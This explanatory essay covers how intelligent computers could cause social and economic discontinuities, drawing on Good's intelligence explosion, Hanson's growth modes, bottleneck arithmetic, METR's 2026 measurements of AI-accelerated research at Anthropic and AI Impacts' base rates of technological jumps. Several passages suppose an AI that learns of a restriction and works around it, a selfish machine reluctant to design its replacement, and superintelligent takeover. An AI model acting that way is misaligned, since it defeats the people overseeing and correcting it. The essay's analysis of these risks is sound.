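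The possible benefits of intelligent computers change what counts as a good response. Lowering the chance that the Atlantic Ocean's circulation shuts down has almost no downside except the cost of doing it. But preventing intelligent computers would also mean giving up the medical advances that Good hoped for in 1962, and delaying them by ten years would harm people who fall ill in those years. How much harm the delay would do depends on whether the machines would be safe, which nobody yet knows.

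Of the ways intelligent computers differ from past discontinuities, their ability to act is probably the one people are least prepared for. The Atlantic does not react to a climate treaty, but currency traders try to guess a central bank's plans, and speculators have defeated many governments that way. An intelligent computer whose goals conflicted with a planned restriction could go further, and might find out about the restriction and work around it. Intelligence does not necessarily lead to this behavior, but the possibility means that a safeguard that works today might fail against a more capable system.

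### Change caused by expectation alone

A bank run can start without any change in the bank's finances. Something similar could happen with intelligent computers, as people, companies and governments respond to machines that do not exist yet. Jedlička makes this argument against scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and politics as AI takes over their roles. He thinks these scenarios portray the public as passive. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise for and against it, and sometimes fight.

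His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He imagines a future conflict between people who depend on the AI industry for their living and people it has displaced. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, the United States and China have different institutions for regulating companies and protecting workers.

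Jedlička therefore separates two events that earlier writers usually treated as one. The technological singularity is a threshold in the development of AI, such as the arrival of AGI or a rapid burst of self-improvement. A "social singularity" is a discontinuity in society caused by the expectation that this threshold is approaching. It could come first, and it could prevent the technological singularity if governments or popular movements stopped the research. In that case, expecting the event would prevent it, whereas expecting a bank to fail during a bank run helps cause the failure. He also considers that society might ignore the warnings, or that a failed revolt might leave the existing powers stronger.

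He counts a response as a social singularity only if it is powerful enough to redirect the development, deployment or governance of AI. Protest, backlash or slow regulation is not enough. But he offers no way to measure when a society has reached that point, and he admits that the timing is hard to predict. Historians might later recognise a social singularity that nobody could have identified at the time. His best-known examples are also imperfect, because the Luddites broke machines that were already in use and so were not reacting to expectation alone.

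Mathematics was an early test. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers between 17 September and 8 October 2026. Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Only 9 per cent said it had risen, according to Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, an Indian news report on the survey. The survey also found that 76.3 per cent expected AI to make permanent academic jobs harder to get.

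The survey seems to show a sudden break in people's plans, even though most respondents still had their posts. They were responding to recent events as well as to expectations. In May an AI model had disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Ten more AI-generated advances followed in August. In September, as the researchers were preparing to send out the survey, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. Young mathematicians had watched machines do a central part of their job, but they had to guess whether universities would still pay people to do it.

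The 70 per cent figure also needs care. Brandenberger et al. call the survey an informal temperature check and distributed it through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats. Worried people may have been more likely to answer. Suppose 1,000 mathematicians received the survey and half of them thought their chances had fallen. If 40 per cent of that half replied, but only 17 per cent of the others did, there would be 200 replies from the first group and 85 from the second, and the result would be 70 per cent. The question also did not mention AI, although everything around it did.

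Money is another possible cause. In March 2025, when the American government was cutting support for science, a third of young biomedical researchers who had expected to pursue an academic career no longer did, according to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026). The survey relied on people's memories of what they had thought six months earlier, which is unreliable, but it suggests that young scientists' plans can change quickly even when AI isn't the cause. Some of the mathematicians may have been worried about the same cuts.

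Not all mathematicians were gloomy. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that many of the more than 20 mathematicians its reporter spoke to at a congress in July were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, at least in the near future. The group included both famous professors and new students, and the conversations took place before the results of August and September, so the difference in outlook could reflect seniority, timing or both.

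The survey is good evidence for the modest part of Jedlička's argument, that people reconsider important decisions before machines can do their whole job. It is not evidence of a social singularity as he defines it, because a student who leaves mathematics does not redirect the development of AI. Such departures might even speed up the adoption of AI, whereas Jedlička's popular revolt would slow it. One respondent feared that an administrator would buy a professor access to AI instead of funding a postdoctoral researcher, who would cost twenty times as much. If enough administrators did so, capable students would leave, and departments with fewer people to do the work would rely on AI more, in a process resembling a bank run.

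### How one break can set off another

Petersen warned that one wild card can make the next more likely, and Bitcoin's fall in December 2026 is a small example. Its price was above $59,000 on Wednesday 2 December, when the US National Security Agency warned that AI models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects data online. By Friday afternoon it had fallen about 18 per cent, to the $48,260 reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Why a cybersecurity scare sent bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies down sharply* (2026).

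The chain of events began with mathematics. The owner of a bitcoin authorises payments with a secret number, and the system is secure only if nobody can work out that number from public information. A thief who could do so could spend other people's coins, and no bank could reverse the payment. The agency had not said that anyone could do this to Bitcoin, and officials saw no immediate widespread threat. Holders sold because the risk had become easier to imagine, and perhaps because they expected others to sell.

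Company shares then fell too. Strategy, the largest corporate owner of bitcoins, lost 13 per cent, and the exchange Coinbase and Circle, which issues a digital currency, each lost about 8 per cent, according to LB.ua's *Криптовалюти дешевшають після попереджень АНБ США про ризики шифрування* (2026). The discovery had affected the savings of people who had never used the AI models involved.

The two-day drop was still far from a currency collapse. If shops set their prices in bitcoins, those prices would have risen by about 22 per cent over the two days, which is fast but well short of Cagan's 50 per cent in a month unless the fall continued. Bitcoin had also traded at about $97,000 earlier in the year, and nearly four fifths of the fall from that level came before the warning. It had also lost about three quarters of its value between November 2021 and the aftermath of the exchange FTX's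 failure a year later, and no AI discovery caused that fall. The warning probably explains most of the two-day drop but little of the longer decline.

Bitcoin would be harder to rescue than the German mark was. A single government ended Germany's hyperinflation with a new currency and a promise to stop printing. Bitcoin has no central authority, which protects it from a government that prints too much money but makes a fast repair more difficult. The Los Angeles Times notes that Bitcoin has no chief executive who could order a change of cryptography, and that a major upgrade would require people around the world to coordinate. Bitcoin's developers have proposed that owners move their coins to safer digital wallets or risk having them frozen.

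A cascade can also start with the climate. Common Dreams' *Experts Who War-Gamed Ocean Current System Collapse Warn* describes a scenario exercise for security experts and officials, published in December 2026 by the Strategic Climate Risks Initiative and two British universities. In the scenario, food prices are already rising when Europe suffers an extraordinary cold spell in the winter of 2030–31. Harvests fail, inflation worsens, and governments set up task forces on the Atlantic circulation. The organisers presented it as a "what-if" rather than a prediction, but each step is plausible. A government that borrowed newly printed money to pay for food could turn a climate shock into a monetary one.

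Links of this kind can lead to errors in a calculation that treats each entry on a list separately. Suppose one break has a 20 per cent chance of happening in a decade. A second has a 30 per cent chance if the first happens and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't, which makes its overall chance 10 per cent. A planner who assumes the two are independent multiplies 20 per cent by 10 per cent and gets a 2 per cent chance of both. The correct figure is 20 per cent of 30 per cent, or 6 per cent, which is three times as high.

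One break can also delay another. A financial crash that made loans expensive would slow the construction of data centres, and a food or energy crisis might push governments to spend their money elsewhere. Other breaks on the list could therefore make intelligent computers arrive later, as well as make their arrival more damaging.

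## Why intelligent computers might change the pace of growth, and what could slow them

Most discontinuities on futurists' lists move a society to a new state and then stop. Intelligent computers might instead change how fast everything else changes, because research is intellectual work. Whether they do depends on how much each improvement in machines would speed up the design of better ones, and on how much of the work would have to wait for steps that machines cannot speed up.

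### Good's intelligence explosion

Before his 1962 essay, I. J. Good had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could use it to design an even better one. He expected an "explosion" to follow, after which nobody would need to work. He thought this could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, so it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

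The best-known version came six years later, when *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Writers now call this an intelligence explosion. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had developed before.

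A machine could start the process without fully meeting Good's definition. It could write poor poetry, for example, and still be enough if it designed computers better than any engineer. A machine that could do most jobs but not AI research could not start the process.

Even if each machine can improve on the last, the argument does not show that the improvements will be large or quick. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. The machines would keep improving indefinitely, but none would ever be as much as 22 per cent better than the first.

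Good considered some possible obstacles. A brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as companies and countries can be too large. This might explain why people are not cleverer, though he preferred other explanations. A selfish machine might not design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself, for example by becoming larger. The editor of the 1962 volume added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them.

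### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, looked for signs in history that growth can suddenly become much faster. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) describes the past two million years as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. Since nobody recorded economic output for most of that time, the economic historian Bradford DeLong estimated it from population, reasoning that most people lived near subsistence and extra production mainly fed extra people. Hanson used DeLong's series but replaced its oldest figures.

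Hanson gave a simpler account in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. The human population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million over roughly two million years of foraging, doubling about every quarter of a million years. Farming populations then doubled about every 900 years, roughly 250 times as fast. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as farming.

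If another jump of similar size followed, Hanson wrote, the world economy would soon take between a week and a month to double. His own figures give a slower range, from about three weeks (fifteen years divided by 250) to three months (fifteen years divided by 60). Even an economy that doubled every three months would grow sixteenfold in a year.

Hanson considers intelligent machines the likeliest cause of such a jump because labour matters to the whole economy. Wages account for about two thirds of income, whereas farming, mining and energy each make up only a few per cent of a rich country's economy, so even a very large improvement in one of them would have a limited effect. Manufacturers could also build machine workers much faster than parents and schools can raise and educate people. Computing has been getting cheaper faster than the economy has grown, and wider use of computers would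 bring more ideas for improving them. Hanson's jump could come from a very large number of copies of a machine that was only as capable as a person, whereas Good's explosion depends on better designs.

Hanson bases his inference about the next jump on only two earlier ones, of about 250-fold and 60-fold. Those two numbers could also indicate a decline. If the next jump were smaller in the same proportion, it would be about 15-fold, and the economy would double once a year.

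The result also depends on which equation Hanson fits to the data. His simpler model adds four processes that each grow at a steady rate. In his preferred model, an old mode with output *x* and a new one with output *y* combine as (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*). A high value of *a* means the new mode replaces the old one abruptly, while a value near zero means they support each other and the change is gradual. He estimated *a* at 2.4 for the move to farming and 0.094 for the move to industry. The table gives the doubling times from each model.

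| Growth mode | Rounded figures from 2008 | Sum of four processes | Hanson's preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 900 years | 860 years | 909 years |
| Intermediate mode | None | 58 years | None |
| Industry | 15 years | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Possible next mode | 3 weeks to 3 months | 2.6 weeks to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

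The two fitted models have almost the same average error, 1.8 per cent for the sum and 1.7 per cent for the preferred model, so the historical data do little to help choose between them. Yet a doubling time of two weeks would mean a very different future from one of four years. The preferred model has an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years because it places the present in the middle of a long transition, before growth has reached full speed.

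Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The model that sums four processes predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it placed the transition to industry about 40 years too late. Hanson concluded that such models are less reliable about timing than about growth rates. The test is fairly easy because industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so it does not show that either model could have predicted industry from the records of a farming society.

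Hanson's dates for a next mode are even less certain. By his count, output doubled nine times under foraging, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, so a new mode would seem overdue. If he instead compares the industrial era with the earlier growth of animal brains, which doubled in size 16 times, the date moves to about 2075. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he concedes that data on the animal, foraging and early farming eras are poor. In the December 2000 version of his paper, he wrote, with what seems the right degree of caution, that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

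The same history can look like one continuous acceleration, with no separate modes. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. After 1975, however, the next doubling took 20 years and the one after that has taken longer still, which counts against expecting the acceleration to continue by itself. In an online discussion, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one participant who had modelled such data said they were so bad that elaborate mathematics might offer no more insight than an informal argument.

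Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, finds no true singularity in history. Printing, industry, nuclear weapons and the internet all caused upheaval, but institutions eventually absorbed each one. Hanson calls the Industrial Revolution a singularity because growth became much faster, so the two disagree mainly about what the word means and could both be right about that period. But the Industrial Revolution took generations, and institutions would find a repeat within five years much harder to absorb.

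### A model of the feedback loop

A short equation makes Good's argument precise enough to show what it depends on. Let A be the level of technology, and suppose that machines do the research and improve as A rises. Then

dA/dt = cA^(1+e)

The left-hand side is the speed at which technology improves, and the constant c sets the initial pace. Dividing both sides by A gives a proportional growth rate of cAᵉ, so e determines how that rate changes as technology improves. If e is zero, technology grows by the same percentage every year. If e is positive, the percentage rises, and if e is negative, it falls.

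When A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2ᵉ, so the next doubling takes 2⁻ᵉ times as long. With e = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes about eight and a half months and the third takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 1/(1 − 0.71), or about 3.4 years. With e = −0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, so progress continues but keeps slowing.

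| Improvement in technology | e = 0.5 | e = 0 | e = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 32 times | 2.8 years | 5 years | 11 years |
| 1,024 times | 3.3 years | 10 years | 75 years |

In the equation, any positive e makes technology infinite at a definite date, which cannot happen in reality. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly from Google DeepMind, calls this pattern hyperbolic growth and notes that limits usually slow it long before it becomes infinite, which makes the curve S-shaped. AI has only just begun to automate AI research, and nobody knows where on the curve the slowdown would start.

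Two opposing effects determine the sign of e. Better machines do more research in a day, but the easy discoveries run out, so each further improvement needs more research. Suppose a doubling of A doubles the research that machines do in a day. If the next doubling of A needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, it takes 1.41/2, or 0.71, of the time, and e is 0.5. If it needs 2.83 times as much, it takes 1.41 times as long, and e is −0.5. The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this process "cognitive reinvestment", and the main question is whether each reinvestment yields enough to make the next one bigger.

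The steady progress of the past decade does not show whether e is positive or negative. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a given sum buys has grown 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of the methods threefold. The combined growth is about 11-fold a year, which they round down to ten. Much of that growth came from rising investment, and the number of researchers also rose to a record. If progress needed all those extra people and chips just to stay steady, e could well be negative, and progress would slow once investment stopped growing. The value of e may also change over time. It could be positive while many easy software improvements remain and turn negative as designers approach physical limits.

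### The bottleneck objection

The steps that can't be sped up limit how much faster a whole process can go. Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Machines could speed up 90 of them, but the other ten can't be shortened, perhaps because they are spent waiting for a long experiment to finish. If machines do their part ten times faster, it takes nine days and the whole project takes 19, which is only 5.3 times faster. If they do it a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if they do it instantly, the project still takes ten days, so it can never go more than ten times faster.

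By Amdahl's law in computer engineering, if a fraction f of the work keeps its old speed and the rest goes s times faster, the whole goes 1/(f + (1 − f)/s) times faster, which can never exceed 1/f. In the growth model, machines would keep improving, but the pace of research would stop rising with them. If discoveries also kept getting harder, each doubling of technology would then take longer than the last, whatever the initial value of e.

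Several things could make up the slow tenth of AI research. Researchers have to train a model to see how well a new method works, and they have a limited number of chips. New chip factories take years to build. The slow fraction may be much larger in other fields, since researchers running a medical trial, for example, have to wait for patients to recover or fall ill.

People who expect an explosion accept the arithmetic but question the conclusion. A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year. That could easily count as a discontinuity by Petersen's test of whether society can respond in time.

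The slow part may also shrink. A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. If better choices cut the ten days of experiments to two and a half, the project's maximum speedup rises from ten times to 40 times. Researchers can also replace some experiments with calculation, and a company that earns more from better models can buy more chips.

However, when one bottleneck eases, another limits progress. A laboratory that no longer waited for programmers might wait for chips, then for electricity, and then for permission to build a power station. The argument depends more on whether the fraction is a hundredth, a tenth or a half than on almost anything else, and people can estimate it only by measuring real research.

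### Measurements of AI research in 2026

Sarma and colleagues think the indicator most relevant to a possible discontinuity is how much AI speeds up AI research. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staffing and code. They also read internal surveys and interviewed about 15 employees.

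One estimate is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. The estimate draws on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. The index mainly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR has warned that it might exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually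 slow, which would make the later period look fast by comparison.

METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved the acceleration by expanding its training computers faster than before. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. On that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

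Employees gave much higher figures, estimating in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company equally. If people did most of their tasks 12 times faster while the company advanced only twice as fast, Amdahl's law would imply that about 45 per cent of the company's work had not sped up.

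METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Outsiders cannot easily check the finding because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the removals in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, arguing that the details could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much.

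If e were positive, each doubling would take less time than the last, after allowing for growth in staff and chips. A doubled pace alone does not give the value of e, because staff who adopt a useful tool might become twice as fast and then stay at that speed. METR has compared only two periods, which is too little to distinguish these cases.

The amount of code that researchers write is less certain evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If they had previously split their time evenly between coding and other work, and each piece of useful code needed a fixed amount of other work, then even instant coding would have let them use at most twice as much code. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other work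 was not such a strict limit, and Kwa concluded that AI coding tools had more than doubled the researchers' effective output.

The conclusion assumes that the extra code is as good and as concise as the old code. But in the discussion of Kwa's note, one reader said that, in their experience, people could test more product ideas, and more cheaply, but found good ones only about as often as before.

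Results from ordinary software development also suggest caution about measuring AI's effect by the amount of code written. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not keep pace either.

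Amdahl's law suggests that if coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, roughly 64 per cent of the work behind a release did not speed up. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56 per cent. The share that did not speed up could be lower, because the 180 per cent increase in coding is the top of the range and measures activity, which is not quite the same as speed. A software company also has to test a product, decide whether to release it and persuade people to use it. An AI laboratory that improves a model for its own researchers can skip much of this, so its feedback loop might run faster than the software industry as a whole.

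In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI can reduce the number of experiments that research needs. They gave AI models eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile instructions. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code to limit the effect of programming skill on the comparison. Each attempt had 120 hours to finish and could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 of them.

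Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding system under the same limits, at least two on each task, without AI help in designing their experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If that expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed ten, the model was twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

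If the result carried over to the 100-day project, it would cut the ten days of experiments to about 4.3 and raise the maximum speedup for the whole project from 10 times to 23 times. But these were small tasks with quick, clear scores, and leading laboratories work with far more chips and less certain measures of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though four tasks are too few for that figure to be reliable. The experts were also better than the models at telling a real improvement from chance.

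Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' efficiency had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that, which looks like the acceleration that Good predicted. But the quality of the final result, ignoring how much computing it took, had doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models were reaching the experts' level much sooner, while the level they reached by the end of the 40 hours was still rising at its old pace. Plotting only one of these trends could make someone too certain about whether an explosion has begun.

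Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. In 540 of the models' final solutions, they found no major component that was new to the research literature. They found none in the human experts' solutions either, so the test does not show that people have an advantage here. It also leaves open whether the recent trend can continue once research needs new ideas and not just good combinations of old ones.

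### Four views of the overall shape

Predictions about the overall shape of the change conflict less than they seem to, because many of them concern different stages of it. RAND distinguishes three stages: capability, deployment and societal transformation.

People who expect a rapid explosion focus on capability. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi takes METR's results to suggest that, on a simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the improvement of AI, may be less than a year away. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better choice of experiments alone would sustain an acceleration rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because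 it assumes that progress on their small tasks carries over to leading laboratories.

The case for a rapid explosion is stronger now than when Good could only reason about it. Its weakest point is still the step from faster research to self-sustaining research. Anthropic told METR that AI mainly assisted human researchers, although there were some signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. If people still choose the problems and judge the results, the hours they can work limit the pace of research.

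Genewein and colleagues think a series of transformations may be a more accurate picture than a single great step. They describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning a system more capable than large organisations of people. Developers could build bigger systems, discover new methods, combine many AI agents or let AI improve itself. These routes could operate together, and each might face its own obstacles. One field of science might change abruptly while researchers in another waited for better instruments.

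Falling costs could produce such a series even if the best models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a fixed task gets at least four times cheaper each year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand in ten. Small companies would become able to afford tasks that only a government could afford before, at a different time for each task. The saving could be smaller if users always needed the newest and largest models, for instance to defend computers against attackers who had them.

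Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to change the economy only as fast as it diffuses. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and diffusion, which is the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Before a hospital can adopt a system that scores well on a test, doctors have to learn when to trust it, managers have to reorganise the wards, and somebody has to be liable for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

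Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the gap between coding activity and software releases. Their account fits medicine and law better than mathematics, where a proof is finished once somebody has checked it, without any organisation having to change. It also depends on people remaining the ones who put AI to use. A system that could manage its own introduction into a company might remove some of the delay, though it could not change liability law.

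The remaining view does not depend on an explosion and could come true even if e were negative. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it could raise the same money from companies run almost entirely by AI, that reason would weaken. Employers would also need fewer workers, and artists might compete with machines for an audience.

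This could happen without anyone deciding to disempower people. A company that insisted on human managers could lose business to one that did not, and a country that protected human jobs might fall behind its rivals. Losses in one area would also make losses in another harder to reverse, because people with less economic power would have less political influence to win it back. Jedlička's objection that the public would notice and resist is strongest early on, while employers still need strikers to return to work and governments still need voters.

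Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), describes a related process with a more abrupt ending. She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulation of smaller harms. Manipulation, insecure computer systems and concentrated economic power could each weaken a society without destroying it. Eventually an event the society would once have survived, such as a large cyberattack, could cause an irreversible collapse. This process resembles Petersen's pile of sand. The collapse would be hard to date because historians would have to choose between the day of the attack and the years in which the society became too weak to withstand it.

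## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

Individual examples cannot settle whether intelligent computers will arrive abruptly, because there are examples on both sides, such as nuclear weapons for an abrupt arrival and chess programs for a gradual one. The base rate, meaning how often comparable technologies have jumped ahead of their trends, would help more. Between 2015 and 2020 the research group AI Impacts collected technologies that seemed to have leapt forward and measured how far each had moved from its earlier trend.

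### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once. Suppose a technology stands at 600 units, has been gaining 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later. The extra 200 units would normally have taken 100 years but took five, so the jump is 95 years. Counting in years lets researchers compare bridges with explosives, which have no other unit in common.

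The size of the jump in years depends on the curve drawn through the earlier data. If the technology had been growing by a steady percentage (2 in 600, or a third of one per cent a year), the rise to 800 would have taken about 86 years, and the jump would be 81. The choice of curve can make a much larger difference. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the best explosives went from about half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its strength over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. On a straight line through those rounded figures, the jump is three million years. On a steady percentage it is about 5,600 years, much closer to AI Impacts' own figure of about 7,000.

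The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and counted any jump that was at least ten years ahead of the trend. They found 88, which came from 63 events. They called jumps of a century or more large, and judged case by case whether the earlier trend was regular enough for the departure to be clear. Only ten of the events produced a jump that was both large and clear. Many of the others may reflect poor records. For example, two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, seem to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, probably because nobody knows much about earlier gins.

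The table lists all ten events, followed by two AI trends that the group also examined.

| Event | Measure | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 years |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message | 1,335 years |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 years |
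| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 years |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 years |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 years |
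| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in labelling images | None above 10 years |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Rating of the best program | None above 10 years |

### Why some technologies jump

Several of the large jumps happened when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further every year after 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could have crossed the ocean at its top speed of 30 miles an hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds.

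A large discontinuity in one trend can be an ordinary event in another, as it was with missiles. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it starts out extremely fast. Anyone who had plotted the speed of rockets against that of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump of 1957.

The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable made short messages much faster but didn't help with long ones. Ships took over a week to cross, while the cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. At that speed, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also failed after about a month. AI Impacts looked at how much information telecommunications could carry and how far, and found no jump between 1840 and 2015 equal to ten years of progress.

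Nuclear weapons look less exceptional when measured by cost. They released far more energy for their weight than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were a cheaper way to produce an explosion. They also drew on a newly discovered source of energy, needed a critical mass of material to work at all, and cost the American government about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Few technologies have all of these features, so nuclear weapons are a poor guide to what usually happens.

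Some jumps came more from ambition than from technical progress. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, mainly because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that size was a good idea. It never filled its cargo holds, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. Its 400-year jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years if one fits a hyperbolic curve to the size of earlier warships. That curve describes past sizes better than it predicts later ones, because it implies infinitely large ships by the late 1860s.

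AlexNet changed its field without a large jump. It was a neural network, a program that learns from examples, and its success in the 2012 ImageNet contest for labelling photographs persuaded many researchers to adopt the same approach. Yet AI Impacts found that it was only a few years ahead of the trend, whether progress was measured by the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. The contest had only two earlier years of results, so nobody can measure the lead precisely. The evidence on chess is better because it covers 34 years, and progress was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out on the graph. Even if a chess program improves by the same amount every year, there will be a year when it starts to beat the world champion.

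Jumps were most common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. AI Impacts found no large jump in the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its main job. Six is a small sample, but the difference makes sense because engineers can often greatly improve one feature by sacrificing others. The German army's Paris Gun, for example, could shell a city from 75 miles away but was too inaccurate to target anything smaller.

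### From a collection of jumps to a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, clear jump. AI Impacts treats this figure as a loose upper bound on the chance that a technology picked at random would have one, because its researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. A few trends covered only short periods and may have jumped at other times, but this probably matters less than how the group chose the trends.

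The group also estimated that a trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large, clear jump in any one year, or about 1 per cent over a decade. That figure has the same bias towards trends that jump. But some of the records go back thousands of years, with very few data points for most of that time, and most of the known jumps happened after 1800, so the rate for a modern technology could be higher.

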